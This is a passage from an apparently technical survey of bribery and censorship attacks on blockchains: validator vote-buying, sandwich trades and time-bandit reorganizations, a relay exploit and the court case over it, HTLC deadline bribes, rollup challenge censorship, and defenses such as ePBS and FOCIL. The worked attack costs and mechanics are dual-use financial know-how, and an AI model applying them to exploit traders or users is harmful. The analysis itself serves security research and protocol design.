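With guided bribes, validators won't all stay honest, because a lone validator can take the money without causing an attack or a fall in price. But validators may stop accepting bribes before the attack succeeds. Once the bribed validators hold almost a third of the stake, the next one to accept would cause the price to fall, and it will refuse if it would lose more than the bribe. With effective bribes, a validator that accepts alone receives nothing, so it has no reason to accept while the others stay honest.

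Slashing, which takes an offender's deposit, and dilution, which excludes offenders from newly issued coins, can each make honesty an equilibrium under guided bribing. This requires each validator's bribe to be no larger than the deposit or new coins it would lose, valued at the price before the attack.

However, everyone taking the bribe can still be an equilibrium, and then the bribe only has to exceed what the deposit would be worth after the attack. Suppose a validator has a deposit worth $80,000 and expects all the others to join. If a successful attack would halve the coin's price, staying honest would save only $40,000, so any bribe above that is enough. If the price would fall by 90%, any bribe above $8,000 is enough. In that case, universal honesty and universal bribery are both stable for bribes between $8,000 and $80,000, and the outcome depends on what validators expect of one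 another.

The further the coin's price falls, the less a validator has to lose from slashing, which runs against Nakamoto's argument that a miner would not want to ruin its own wealth. If the coin would become worthless, slashing offers no protection in this equilibrium.

Karakostas and colleagues also show that if the briber's total budget is at most a third of all deposits, then however the briber divides the money, there is an equilibrium in which the attack fails. In January 2024 this limit was $21.5 billion for Ethereum and $216 million for Tezos, a smaller proof-of-stake network. But the result does not rule out worse equilibria at the same budget.

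In their model, every offender loses the whole deposit. Under Ethereum's correlation penalty, a bribe of 1 ETH would attract only about 1% of the stake, if validators foresee how many others will accept. Recruiting a third of the stake would still cost close to 32 ETH per validator, not counting any fall in the price of ETH.

### When the bribed validators control the punishment

So far we have assumed that proof of a double vote always leads to confiscation (π = 1). *Too Late to Slash* (Chung and Liu-Zhang, 2026) drops this assumption, because a large enough coalition can keep the proof out of every block.

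In their scheme, validators use a contract to register their willingness to attack. Ordinary slashing rules do not punish registering, because it involves no conflicting votes. At a deadline, the contract checks whether the volunteers have enough stake to finalize two conflicting blocks and keep any transaction out of the chain. If they do not, they return to honest validation and lose nothing. If they do, they sign both blocks, keep the evidence out of the chain, and withdraw their stake. Since π is now zero, the scheme is an equilibrium for any positive gain.

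The coalition can survive rewards for informers if the contract requires each member to put down a deposit and destroys all the deposits when any member is slashed.

Chung and Liu-Zhang call the scheme idealized. It ignores any fall in the coin's price and assumes that all withdrawals go through in time. On Ethereum, the coalition would need about two thirds of the stake. With the total stake at its September 2026 level, withdrawing that much through the exit queue would take nearly 17 months, and the coalition would have to suppress the evidence throughout. Users would have plenty of time to agree on a fork that confiscated the coalition's coins.

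A smaller coalition is more exposed to betrayal. *STAKE* (Naderi and Gramoli, 2026) proposes a protocol in which a bribed validator can pretend to join the attack, collect its partners' contradictory signatures and receive part of their slashed stake. All participants send their messages encrypted and reveal them later, so the attackers cannot tell who has betrayed them until it is too late. The protocol needs only slightly more than a third of participants to be honest, but each participant's stake must be large enough relative to the coins it could double-spend.

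### Are such markets in use?

None of these studies documents a bribery market among Ethereum's validators. The rarity of missed slots suggests that nobody is selling influence over the proposer draw on a large scale. Alpturer and colleagues add that systematic profit-taking across several consecutive blocks is also weak at present. This evidence is indirect, and little of it concerns votes. Karakostas and colleagues note that bribery is hard to detect when the payment happens outside the blockchain.

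Setting up the contracts takes little money or technical work. Soóki-Tóth and colleagues published working code for all three, and deploying one cost between $5 and $8 in fees in July 2025. Communicating with validators may also be fairly easy. More than 90% of them run mev-boost, software that lets proposers outsource the building of their blocks, and Sarenche and colleagues suggest that an extension of it could carry an attacker's instructions.

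*Competition, Collusion, and Corruption* (2026) tested how well bribing validators can replace owning them in an attack on another protocol, Bullshark, in which validators' blocks refer to one another. The attacker wanted other validators to omit references to one victim's block, which the rules allow. Acting alone, the attacker succeeded 38.1% of the time. With three bribed validators it succeeded 66.3% of the time, compared with 58.2% for an attacker that controlled four validators itself. Omitting references also weakens a validator's own blocks, and bribery shifted this harm from the attacker to the validators it paid.

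### Proposed remedies

Raising rewards for honest work makes bribes more expensive, but votes are so cheap to buy that it would not help much. A tenfold increase would raise the maximum cost of the vote attack from 0.09 to 0.9 ETH and, by the formula that Soóki-Tóth and colleagues use, create about nine million more ETH each year. Higher rewards do not help against commitment attacks, because the proposer threatens to withhold those same rewards.

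Faster finality would be a stronger defense. If each block became final within its own slot, a briber could no longer replace it by buying votes that carry no penalty. The briber would have to pay validators holding at least a third of the stake to double-sign, which would raise the price from cents per vote towards the value of the stake. A briber could still delay finality by paying validators to withhold their votes, which is not slashable.

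A random number that no proposer can influence would end the market in proposer draws, but it would not affect the other two markets. Smaller changes might be enough in the meantime. Alpturer and colleagues calculate that longer epochs reduce the gains from manipulation, and that penalties for missing slots at the end of an epoch can make honest proposing the best strategy or very close to it. Those penalties would also fall on proposers whose machines had failed.

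Slower withdrawals are meant to deter paid exits by making validators wait for their coins. At the exit model's 8% discount rate, waiting a year for 32 ETH costs about 2.4 ETH, which would raise the 9.23 ETH bribe by only a quarter. Soóki-Tóth and colleagues expect a long delay to make the attack impractical, but on these figures the delay would have to last several years, and honest validators would wait just as long.

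## The market for transaction order

In the earlier examples, the briber used savings or a payment the briber meant to take back. Bribes can also be funded with profits that depend on the order of transactions. On a blockchain that hosts exchanges, a trade may be worth thousands of dollars more in one position in a block than in another, and whoever orders the block can take that profit or sell the position.

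### What counts as extractable value

*Flash Boys 2.0* (Daian, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2019) introduced the term "miner-extractable value", or MEV, for the total value that miners can obtain by manipulating transactions over a given period. Under proof of stake, proposers have this power, so the M now usually stands for "maximal".

For a single block, let B be the set of all valid blocks that a proposer could publish, using any of the pending transactions in any order and adding transactions of its own. Let w(b) be the proposer's gain from block b, apart from the fixed reward. The extractable value is the largest gain available:

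MEV = max w(b), over all b in B.

The total a proposer can earn from a block includes ordinary fees, which users pay to have their transactions included. If the highest-fee transactions would earn the proposer 0.05 ETH and the best possible block would earn 0.30 ETH, the other 0.25 ETH comes from choosing which transactions to include and in what order. Daian and colleagues call this part "order optimization fees". These fees are small on Bitcoin, where most payments have the same effect in any order.

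### A sandwich trade

Many exchanges on Ethereum are contracts that hold reserves of two assets and trade with anyone at a price set by a formula, commonly one that keeps the product of the reserves constant. Suppose a contract holds $1,000,000 in a dollar-backed coin and 1,000,000 tokens, so the price starts at $1. Alice offers $100,000 for tokens. If nobody else trades first, the contract must end up with 1,000,000 × 1,000,000 / 1,100,000 = 909,091 tokens, so Alice receives 90,909. Because the price may move while her order is pending, she sets it to cancel if she would receive over 5% fewer tokens than that.

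A searcher, a trader whose software looks for such opportunities, sees the pending order and places one trade on each side of it:

| Trade, in order | Pays | Receives |
|---|---|---|
| Searcher buys | $25,000 | 24,390 tokens |
| Alice buys | $100,000 | 86,721 tokens |
| Searcher sells | 24,390 tokens | $30,045 |

The searcher makes $5,045. Alice gets 4,188 fewer tokens than she would have, and at the new price they are worth about as much as the searcher's profit. If the exchange charged a typical fee of 0.3%, the searcher would make about $190 less.

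Other searchers can see Alice's order too, so they compete for the position in front of hers. In 2019 they competed by raising their public fee offers, often within fractions of a second. Daian and colleagues found that the bots gradually settled on raises close to 12.5%, the smallest that one popular client allowed. In their model this is a form of tacit collusion, because small raises preserve the profit for longer and a bot that jumps ahead provokes its rival into bidding the whole profit away. Even with minimum raises, the miner would receive the whole profit after about 17 rounds.

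### Where a fee becomes a bribe

Suppose a searcher offers $4,000 of that $5,045 to have its purchase placed first. The money comes from extractable value, but the payment is a fee rather than a bribe because Ethereum's protocol lets proposers order transactions as they like.

A private payment for the same position is not a bribery attack in the sense used here, because the proposer still publishes a valid block on the right branch. It is still harder to classify, because rivals can't see the price or outbid it, and trading ahead of customers' orders is often illegal in a regulated market.

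Paying miners or validators to rebuild a past block is a bribe, because rebuilding it means abandoning the branch that the protocol requires them to follow. The payment may look like an ordinary fee, as in a whale transaction. A miner with a majority of the hash power could also rebuild the block alone and keep the proceeds, which would be an attack without a bribe.

### When rewriting history pays

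Daian and colleagues searched about 3.5 million Ethereum blocks up to March 2019 for transactions that combined several trades and left the trader with more of every asset involved. About 3.6% of the blocks contained one. Most of the profits were small, but in 12,002 blocks these trades accounted for over half of the value a miner could have taken.

An error in an exchange's pricing formula allowed a trade worth 101.6 ETH in the richest block. The block reward was 3 ETH and the ordinary fees came to 0.022 ETH. A rival miner could earn about 3 ETH by building on this block, or over 100 ETH by replacing it and making the trade itself. The rival could attract other miners to its replacement by leaving some of the money for whoever mined the next block. Earlier researchers had called this an undercutting attack and expected it to become a problem for Bitcoin only when fees exceeded the block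 reward.

In a time-bandit attack, the attacker rewrites past blocks to capture trading profits that originally went to others. Suppose a token on an exchange contract rises from $1 to $3 in a day. The attacker rewrites that day's blocks to buy a million tokens at $1 in place of the original buyers, then resells them at $3 for a gain of $2 million. Renting a majority of Ethereum's hash power for 24 hours cost an estimated $1.78 million in March 2019, which would leave about $220,000.

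In some ways, the example makes the attack look easier than it would be. Buying a million tokens would push up the price, the attacker needs buyers at $3, and that much hash power may not be available to rent. But the example also leaves out the block rewards the attacker would earn. In the earlier example based on Moroz and colleagues' model, counting those rewards reduced the net cost per block to 15% of the block reward. At a reward of 3 ETH, an average of 0.45 ETH in extractable value per block would cover that cost. Daian and colleagues give evidence of what an attack could earn but do not document an actual attack.

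Bob decides how long to wait before accepting a payment by guessing what an attacker could gain. If other people's trades can fund a reorganization, it may erase even a small payment to him, so the payment's size is a poor guide to the risk.

Ethereum's move to proof of stake limits how far back such an attack can reach. The likely targets are blocks that are not yet final, roughly those from the last 15 minutes. The reward for attacking them can far exceed the price of votes. Soóki-Tóth and colleagues' vote-buying attack requires at most 0.09 ETH in bribes, so a block worth 101.6 ETH would cover them more than a thousand times over.

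### How MEV-Boost organizes the market

In 2019, Daian and colleagues saw no sign that trading bots were colluding with miners. By 2022 there was standard software for cooperation between traders and proposers. The company Flashbots introduced MEV-Boost that year. It works like this:

1. Searchers send builders bundles of transactions that must stay together, along with a bid for each bundle.
2. Builders combine the bundles with public and private transactions into full blocks. Each builder sends its block to a relay, an intermediary, with an offer of payment to the proposer.
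3. The relay shows the proposer the offer and the block's header, a short summary that conceals the transactions.
4. The proposer signs the header with the best offer.
5. The relay releases the contents, and the block goes out to the network.

The contents stay hidden until step 5 because a proposer who saw a profitable trade could copy it and discard the builder's block. Once the proposer has signed, replacing the block means signing a second header for the same slot, which is a slashable offence. The rest of the arrangement depends on trust:

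| Who trusts | Whom | To do what |
|---|---|---|
| Users who send orders privately | Builder | Not trade against them |
| Searcher | Builder | Keep the bundle intact and not copy it |
| Builder | Relay | Report its bid accurately and keep the contents secret |
| Proposer | Relay | Deliver a valid block that pays what the builder offered |

### The Peraire-Bueno case

In April 2023, the brothers Anton and James Peraire-Bueno, who ran an Ethereum validator, used a gap in a relay's checks to take about $25 million from sandwich bots in 12 seconds. *The 12-Second Relay Bug Behind the MIT MEV Acquittal* (Chowdhary, 2026) summarizes the court's account. The brothers placed eight bait transactions for the bots to sandwich. When the Ultrasound relay offered a block containing the bots' trades, the validator signed a header with two important fields set to zero. The relay released the block's contents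 without checking those fields. The brothers could then replace some of the transactions with their own before the block became part of the chain.

Prosecutors showed the jury that one bot had swapped $2.3 million for tokens worth $8.25 before the brothers interrupted its sequence of trades.

Slashing could not have deterred this, because a whole stake of 32 ETH was worth very little compared with $25 million. The bots' owners depended on the relay to keep their trades secret, and if it failed, their only recourse was the courts.

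US prosecutors indicted the brothers in May 2024 on charges that included wire fraud and conspiracy to launder money. It was the first federal prosecution of such a scheme, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US judge acquits MIT-educated brothers in $25 million cryptocurrency heist case*. The jury deadlocked in November 2025, and Judge Jessica Clarke acquitted both men on 16 November 2026. Chowdhary reports that she directed the clerk to close the case, so there will be no retrial.

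The wire fraud charge against the brothers failed because it required a material misrepresentation. Clarke found that the false fields "had no effect on the behavior of its recipient", since the relay never checked them. The money-laundering charge failed too, because it depended on proceeds from the alleged fraud. In *Code is Law*, Toon (2026) quotes Clarke's description of Ethereum as "a trustless, highly adversarial environment with no terms of use".

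Industry lawyers welcomed the defeat of what they called the prosecution's "honest validator" theory. Peter Van Valkenburgh of Coin Center, an advocacy group, had worried that it would let the government "impose its own code of conduct on Ethereum validators". A broad version of the theory could have made many departures from expected validator behaviour count as fraud, perhaps including some of the paid votes described earlier.

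The ruling is narrower than some who celebrated it suggested. Clarke decided only that the trial evidence could not support the charges, not whether the conduct was right or whether it broke laws that prosecutors had not invoked. A court might rule differently on a scheme in which a relay relied on false information, or on one carried out on a platform whose users had agreed to terms. The ruling also leaves open whether the bots' own sandwich trades were lawful.

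### Equal pay for proposers, concentration among builders

Without an auction, a validator's income from extractable value would depend on trading skill. A large staking company could hire traders and earn more from each block than somebody running one validator at home, then use the extra income to attract more stake. Under MEV-Boost, both can take the highest bid for a block without knowing how to trade, so the large company need not earn more per block, though it still proposes more blocks.

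Skill and access to orders still matter among builders, and a builder with an advantage can use it to gain more. Suppose any competent builder can make a block worth 0.10 ETH from public transactions, while one builder also receives private orders worth another 0.05 ETH. That builder can win every auction by bidding just over 0.10 ETH and keep almost 0.05 ETH. It can spend part of that on exclusive deals with wallets and searchers, which widen its lead. Searchers in a hurry also prefer the builder that wins most often, because it is most likely to get their trades into the next block.

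Sigma Prime's *The case against EIP-7732 for Glamsterdam* describes block building as an "already highly centralized market". Builders don't vote in Ethereum's consensus, but a dominant builder chooses the contents of blocks for many independent validators. Relays can exercise similar power, and some have used it to filter out transactions involving sanctioned addresses.

### Moving the auction into the protocol

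Ethereum's developers plan to make the exchange between builder and proposer part of the protocol through EIP-7732, one of the main changes in the Glamsterdam upgrade. As Monnot, d'Amato and colleagues, in *EIP-7732*, explain, the proposer's block would no longer contain the transactions. It would carry a builder's signed commitment to reveal them later, including the hash that the revealed contents must match. A slot would go as follows:

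1. Builders, who must have staked ETH, offer the proposer signed commitments and bids.
2. The proposer includes one commitment in its block at the start of the slot, and the protocol deducts the bid from the builder's stake.
3. Validators attest to the proposer's block.
4. The builder reveals the transactions later in the slot, and a separate committee of validators votes on whether they arrived on time.

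The proposer gets paid even if the builder reveals nothing, so it no longer has to trust a relay for payment. Builders are protected too, because the block's contents stay secret until the proposer has committed. Another survey titled *SoK*, on Ethereum's builder market, concludes that proposers can then no longer cheat builders. That includes the trick the Peraire-Buenos used, but the next proposer might still try to buy votes to displace the revealed block and take its profitable trades.

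Relays will probably survive in some form. *Glamsterdam*, ethereum.org's page on the upgrade, says that builders and proposers may still use them for features the protocol lacks. Even *Glamsterdam's Hidden Gem*, which recommends EIP-7732 as Ethereum's highest priority, accepts that no design can completely remove the incentive to use outside software. It finds a stronger case for the proposal in separating the transactions from the block, which gives them more time to spread through the network and so leaves room for larger blocks. Ethereum.org says they would have about nine seconds instead of two.

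Sigma Prime, which develops Ethereum software, argued that most of this gain in capacity was available without building payments into the protocol. It also objected that requiring builders to stake ETH would make it harder for newcomers to enter a market that already had too few competitors. Still, it considered EIP-7732 possibly the best and most complete design available. The proposal does not prevent sandwich trades or stop private orders from favouring the largest builders.

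### Withheld blocks and disposable identities

*The Free Option Problem of ePBS* (2025) points out that the delay between commitment and disclosure lets a builder watch prices after winning the auction and withhold its data if a trade in the block has become unprofitable. Under MEV-Boost, a builder would need a relay's cooperation to do this.

Let b be the builder's bid and v the value of the whole block to the builder at the time of the reveal. Revealing earns v − b, while withholding loses b. Since the builder pays the bid either way, withholding is better whenever v is negative. For example, suppose the block contains 0.5 ETH in fees and a 100 ETH trade that the builder planned to offset on another exchange. If the price moves 0.8% against the trade, revealing the block would lose 0.8 ETH on the trade and earn 0.5 ETH in fees, so withholding saves 0.3 ETH.

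Everyone else's transactions in that block then have to wait. The proposer is not harmed and may gain, since builders can afford to bid more for a block they are free to abandon. Antoine (2026), in *The Free Option Hidden in ePBS*, notes that a builder who withholds pays no penalty beyond its bid. A penalty of 0.3 ETH would remove the incentive in this example, but a larger price movement would restore it, and honest builders with connection problems would also have to pay the penalty. The option to withhold is worth most when prices move quickly, which is also when many users urgently need to trade.

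Proposers could refuse bids from builders with a record of withholding. But *Ethereum's Glamsterdam Test Puts Builder Trust Under Pressure* (Brooks, 2026) lists disposable builder identities among the upgrade's risks. A bad reputation does little harm to a builder that can cheaply register again under a new key. A larger required stake would make new identities more expensive, but it would also strengthen Sigma Prime's objection about newcomers.

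### Where Glamsterdam stands

The developers activated Glamsterdam on Sepolia, a public test network, on 6 October 2026. They had planned to activate it on Hoodi, the last test network before the main one, on 26 October, but postponed this after a security firm found existing contracts that new transaction charges could make vulnerable. The delay was unrelated to EIP-7732. On 26 November they decided to go ahead without changing the protocol, and the Ethereum Foundation (2026) now lists the Hoodi activation for 15 December. The main network still had no activation date at the beginning of December (Chowdhary, 2026, *Ethereum Sets Glamsterdam Hoodi Activation for Dec. 15*).

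The same upgrade would weaken one of the protections behind slashing. According to Ethereum.org's page, stake could leave about four times as fast at current staking levels. A third of the stake could then withdraw in about two months instead of eight, and a coalition with two thirds would have to suppress evidence of its guilt for about four months instead of nearly 17. Nodes would need a recent checkpoint from a source they trust after about 7 days offline instead of 15.7.

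## Censorship and rules that force inclusion

A proposer or builder can be paid to keep a rival's transaction out of a block, just as they can be paid to include one. Censorship here means leaving out a valid transaction because of who sent it or what it would do, even though it pays the going fee and the block has room for it. A proposer who leaves out Alice's payment because better-paying transactions fill the block is not censoring her, since the protocol lets proposers prioritize transactions by fee.

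If the producers of a share c of all blocks ignore Alice's transaction and the rest treat it normally, she waits 1/(1 − c) slots on average. On Ethereum that is 24 seconds if half of the blocks exclude her, two minutes at 90% and 20 minutes at 99%. The delay becomes permanent only if a majority of voters also reject every block that contains her transaction, which keeps those blocks out of the chain. Berger, Felten and colleagues (2025), in *Economic Censorship Games in Fraud Proofs*, call this "strong" censorship.

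### Sanctions filtering since 2022

Ethereum's best-known case of censorship resulted from US sanctions rather than bribes. In August 2022 the Treasury sanctioned Tornado Cash, a set of contracts that mixes users' deposits to hide the coins' origin. Some builders then left out transactions involving the listed addresses, as Fox, Pai and Resnick (2023) note in *Censorship Resistance in On-Chain Auctions*, and some relays refused to pass on blocks that contained them. The software company Ethernal, citing the tracking site mevwatch, says this censorship peaked at more than 70% of blocks. A validator could take part unintentionally by accepting the best bid from a relay that filtered blocks.

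If 70% of blocks came from censoring parties, the average wait would be 40 seconds instead of 12, and about one transaction in six would wait for more than a minute. *Blockchain Censorship*, a 2023 study by Anton Wahrstätter and colleagues, attributed 46% of blocks to censoring parties and found that the affected transactions took about 85% longer on average, as the formula predicts for that share. Validators kept voting for blocks that contained Tornado Cash transactions, so the filtering never excluded those transactions entirely.

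The Treasury lifted its sanctions on Tornado Cash in March 2025, after an appeals court ruled that the department had exceeded its authority. This removed one reason for builders to filter Tornado Cash transactions, but other Ethereum addresses remain under sanctions, and builders can still filter any transaction they choose. According to *Hegotá*, ethereum.org's page on the upgrade planned after Glamsterdam, users can still only wait if enough builders ignore them.

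### The price of keeping a transaction out

A censor without legal power can pay. Suppose Alice offers a tip of t to whoever includes her transaction, and the block has room. A proposer who leaves it out loses t, so Bob has to offer at least t to keep her out. If her transaction is useful only within the next k slots, he has to pay k proposers in turn, and the price of censorship is

k × t.

Fox and colleagues define a blockchain's censorship resistance as the lowest cost of keeping a transaction out for a given period. If Alice wants her transaction included and Bob wants it kept out, Alice has the advantage over a long period because she pays her tip once, while Bob must pay the same amount in every slot.

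For example, Alice holds a contract that lets her buy 10 ETH from Bob at $3,000 each until noon. The market price is $3,500, so using the contract would earn her $5,000 at Bob's expense. If she sends her transaction ten minutes before noon with a tip of $1, Bob can block it for all 50 slots for little more than $50. To make this unprofitable, she has to offer a tip of at least $5,000 divided by the number of slots left:

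| Time left when Alice sends | Slots | Tip that protects her |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 5 | $1,000 |
| 10 minutes | 50 | $100 |
| 1 hour | 300 | $17 |
| 1 day | 7,200 | $0.69 |

The table assumes that every proposer would accept a large enough bribe. If 10% of them refused all bribes, Bob's chance of keeping Alice out for 50 slots would be about 0.5%, whatever he paid. Over one or two slots he would usually succeed, so censorship is most dangerous when the deadline is short.

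Fox and colleagues study an extreme case, an auction that accepts bids in only one block. Two bidders submit sealed bids for an item that each values at a random amount between 0 and 1. One bidder can see the other's tip and pay the proposer to leave out that bid. The honest bidder's best tip is half its value for the item, and the briber wins three quarters of the time. The seller, who would earn 1/3 on average in a normal auction of this kind, earns nothing, because whenever the briber wins there is no second bid to set the price.

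Adding honest bidders makes the briber more likely to win. The briber has to pay to censor all of their bids, so each tip helps protect the other bids, but a bidder gains from its own tip only if it wins the auction. Each bidder therefore tips less and hopes the others will pay, and with many bidders the briber almost always wins. Running the auction over more blocks restores fair competition only if the number of blocks grows faster than the number of bidders.

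### Bribing miners to wait for a refund

Payment channels such as Bitcoin's Lightning network, and swaps between blockchains, use hash time-locked contracts (HTLCs), which depend on deadlines. For example, Bob locks up $10,000, which Alice can take by revealing a secret before the deadline. After the deadline, Bob can take it back. *Bribe & Fork* (2024) describes the general weakness: when two transactions compete for the same coins, the owner of the one that becomes valid later can bribe miners to ignore the one that is valid now.

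Bob could simply attach a large fee to his refund. Suppose a miner has just found the last block before the deadline. If it includes Alice's claim, it earns her fee f. If it leaves the claim out, it has a chance equal to its share λ of the hash power of finding the next block and earning Bob's fee F. Waiting is better if

λF > f.

If Alice's fee f is $1 and Bob's fee F is $25, a pool with 30% of the hash power expects $7.50 from waiting, while a miner with 2% expects only $0.50, so it takes Alice's $1. Further from the deadline, waiting pays only if every other miner also waits, which makes it unattractive even to large pools. *A Composable Game-Theoretic Framework for Blockchains* (2025) calculates that a 144-block deadline, as in Lightning, is safe as long as Bob's fee is less than about 36 times Alice's in one case and about 4 times in another. To rule out a bribe worth the whole $10,000,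 Alice would need to pay about $280 in the first case and $2,500 in the second.

Bob can instead recruit smaller miners by paying for every block. *Decentralized Exchange that Mitigate a Bribery Attack* (2025) describes an attack in which he publishes a contract that promises a bribe b to each miner who leaves out Alice's claim. Miners reserve their bribes as they find blocks and collect them after the deadline. If there are k blocks before the deadline and one more for the refund, Bob's profit is the locked amount minus (k + 1) × b and two transaction fees. At $2 a block, delaying Alice's claim for 144 blocks costs Bob $290 in bribes and wins him $10,000.

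However, the attack requires all miners to accept the bribe. A miner with 1% of the hash power has a 76% chance of finding at least one of 144 blocks, so one small miner who refuses will probably ruin the attack. This protection depends on miners who ignore their own profit. In *MAD-HTLC* (2020), Tsabary and colleagues object that the standard contract relies on such benevolence even though miners work for money. They also wrote working mining software that accepts these bribes, to show that it is not hard to make.

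Their repair gives miners something better than the bribe. As *4-Swap* (2025) explains it, Bob locks up a premium as well as the payment, and needs a secret of his own to claim a refund of the payment. With a payment of $10,000 and a premium of $1,000, there are three outcomes:

- Alice reveals her secret in time and takes the $10,000. Bob gets his premium back after the deadline.
- Alice never claims. After the deadline, Bob reveals his secret and takes back the full $11,000.
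- Alice reveals her secret, miners hold her claim back, and Bob asks for a refund. Both secrets are now public, and anyone who has both may take the $11,000. A miner does so, and Bob gets nothing.

The name stands for mutual assured destruction, because Alice loses her money as well. Bob should expect this and therefore not bribe anyone.

The repair works only if Bob and the miners do not make a deal. A miner who has seen Alice's secret in her pending claim could offer Bob $5,000 for his, then use both to take the $11,000. The miner would gain $6,000 and Bob would get $5,000 instead of his $1,000 premium, at Alice's expense. Sarisht Wadhwa and colleagues described such attacks in 2022 and called them reverse bribery. If using both secrets destroyed the $10,000 and let the miner keep only the premium, Bob and the miner would have nothing extra to share.

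### Censoring a challenge to a false claim

Much larger sums depend on a deadline on Ethereum. An optimistic rollup executes transactions outside Ethereum and posts the results there. The three largest, Arbitrum, Base and Optimism, held over $30 billion in February 2025. Anyone can post a claim about a rollup's current balances by locking up a deposit, and the claim stands unless somebody disputes it. A dispute is a series of moves, each an Ethereum transaction. An honest party that gets its moves onto the chain in time is sure to win, so an attacker with a false claim would want to keep those moves out.

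The major rollups allow about seven days. Berger and colleagues write that this figure is based on an assumption of strong censorship, and that Ethereum's developers widely believe users would agree on a fork within a week to stop a majority from excluding transactions. Berger and colleagues, most of whom work at Offchain Labs, which develops Arbitrum, asked whether a week is also enough against an attacker who has no stake and only bribes proposers.

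Let k be the number of slots in the challenge period, N the number of moves the defender must make, D the defender's budget and A the attacker's. In each slot the defender bids for inclusion, and the attacker sees the bid and decides whether to match it. Whoever wins the slot pays. The defender's best plan is to bid D/N every time, since it can then afford all N moves. The attacker has to leave it with fewer than N slots, which means winning k − N + 1 of them at D/N each. The attacker can therefore force a win if

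(k − N + 1) × D/N ≤ A.

Arbitrum's week-long challenge period has about 50,000 slots, and a dispute can take 60 moves. An attacker who won might steal about $10 billion, so Berger and colleagues assume the attacker would spend at most that much. The defender then needs about $12 million, or $200,000 for each move. With a one-day challenge period, the same formula gives $84 million.

The defender does better if some proposers don't sell their blocks. About 2% of proposers use the default rule in Ethereum's software, which picks transactions by their fee per unit of computation. To keep the defender out of such a block, the attacker has to fill it with better-paying transactions, at about 60 times the defender's cost. This lowers the required budget to $5.6 million. The defender also needs only 60 slots out of 50,000, so if slightly more than 0.12% of proposers included its moves regardless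 of the fee, it would probably win with very little money.

The model assumes the attacker can respond to every bid, which is pessimistic. It also considers only one dispute, which is optimistic because an attacker willing to put down more deposits can start several at once and force the defender to make more moves. The model leaves out the base fee, the part of Ethereum's transaction price that rises when blocks are full.

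### Several proposers at once

Bribery is cheap in all of these cases because a single party decides what goes into each block. Fox and colleagues propose that m proposers publish blocks in the same slot and that a transaction counts if any of them includes it. The sender offers a small tip t to each proposer that includes the transaction if more than one does, and a large tip T if only one does.

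A proposer who thinks the others have taken a bribe can earn T by including the transaction, so Bob has to offer each of them at least T. Keeping Alice out for one slot costs him

m × T,

and k slots cost k × m × T. When nobody is bribing, all the proposers include the transaction and Alice pays only m × t. With 16 proposers, a small tip of $0.10 and a large one of $100, Alice pays $1.60 and Bob would have to pay $1,600. With a single proposer, a tip of $1.60 would cost him just $1.60 to beat.

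The proposers could still cooperate against Alice by agreeing that only one of them will include her transaction and splitting the $100. Her transaction would go through, but at a much higher price. Fox and colleagues find that this outcome is not stable if the small tip is above zero, because every other proposer could earn a little by including the transaction too. A binding agreement among the proposers might prevent them from doing so.

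There are practical problems as well. Somebody has to decide the order of transactions that arrive in separate blocks, many blocks would repeat the same transactions, and attackers would have more ways to flood the network.

### FOCIL, step by step

Ethereum's developers have designed a more limited version, introduced in *Fork-Choice enforced Inclusion Lists (FOCIL)* (Thomas, Barnabé and colleagues, 2024). One builder still assembles the block, but other validators can require the builder to include certain transactions. FOCIL uses a committee of 16 validators, newly selected for each slot, because a censor could easily defeat a single validator's inclusion list by bribing or threatening that validator.

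Thiery, D'Amato and colleagues (2024), in *EIP-7805*, specify the process for a block in slot N + 1. It builds on EIP-7732, under which the proposer commits to a builder's block before seeing the transactions:

1. In the first nine seconds of slot N, each committee member publishes a list of pending transactions, up to 8 kilobytes long.
2. At nine seconds, validators stop adding to the set of lists they will enforce. The builder has the last three seconds of the slot to collect any lists it has missed and fit their transactions into its block.
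3. At the start of slot N + 1, the proposer chooses a bid from a builder who has acknowledged every list the proposer has seen.
4. Between three and six seconds into the slot, the builder reveals the transactions. Validators look for any listed transaction that is missing and check whether it could have gone at the end of the block.
5. If it could have, the validators who vote in slot N + 2 treat slot N + 1 as empty. The proposer's block stays in the chain, but the builder's transactions do not.

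The builder may put listed transactions anywhere in the block. If a committee member publishes two different lists for the same slot, validators ignore both, so the member can't trap a builder by showing different lists to different people.

With inclusion lists, a builder could no longer filter out transactions involving sanctioned addresses unnoticed. If a list contained such a transaction, the builder would have to include it, fill the block with other transactions, or lose the slot's profits.

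### When one honest member is enough

FOCIL needs only one of the 16 members to list Alice's transaction. If a share h of validators would do so, the chance that at least one of them is on the committee is 1 − (1 − h)^16:

| Share of validators who would list it | Listed in a given slot | Still unlisted after 5 slots (1 minute) |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 15% | 45% |
| 5% | 56% | 1.7% |
| 10% | 81% | 0.02% |
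| 25% | 99% | about 1 in 10 billion |

Willing members can still leave out a transaction if many are pending, since a list has room for only a few dozen. Thiery and colleagues let each client's developers decide whether to choose transactions by fee, by waiting time or at random.

Berger and colleagues estimate that a committee of about 20 would reduce the budget an Arbitrum defender needs from $12 million to around $600,000. But in their model the defender pays the members who include its transaction, so the attacker has to outbid the defender for every member. FOCIL pays committee members nothing, because its designers thought a fee system would add too much complexity and chose to rely on altruism. A rational member therefore loses nothing by accepting even a tiny bribe, and the protection comes from the members who would refuse one. Bob could offer all 16 members a dollar each, but he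 would waste his money if even one refused.

Validators accept a block that omits a listed transaction if the block had no room for it, because otherwise a long list could make a valid block impossible. A builder can exploit this by filling the block with its own transactions. This soon becomes expensive, since Ethereum raises its base fee by up to 12.5% after each full block, and ten minutes of full blocks would multiply the fee by about 360.

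Blocks also have a size limit in bytes, and the defence is weaker against a builder who fills a block to that limit. If Ethereum raises its computation limit per block far enough, a builder could reach the size limit first, and the cost of excluding a transaction this way would stop growing. Thiery and colleagues estimate that this could happen at a limit of about 260 million gas, Ethereum's unit of computation, or about 100 million once a planned new transaction type is in use. They call the current rule a stopgap.

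**Exempt transactions.** *Hegotá Headliner Proposal*, which argues for FOCIL, promises that any transaction valid under the protocol will be included within a bounded time. But the current specification exempts transactions that carry blobs, the bulk data that rollups post. It also exempts frame transactions, a new type planned for the same upgrade that would let accounts set their own rules for approving payments. A companion proposal would define which frame transactions validators can check and enforce.

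FOCIL's inclusion lists work only because validators refuse to build on a block that ignores them. If validators with a majority of the stake collude, they can accept such blocks, or reject every block that includes a transaction they want to censor. FOCIL can't prevent this, and users would have to agree on a fork that abandons the majority's chain. With FOCIL, a censor must therefore control a majority of the stake rather than a few builders, at least for transactions that committee members are willing to list.

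The committee's list also guarantees that a transaction enters the block, but not where it is placed. A builder can put Alice's trade last, after its own trades have moved the price. Her transaction also has to be public for the committee to list it.

### Hiding transactions from the censor

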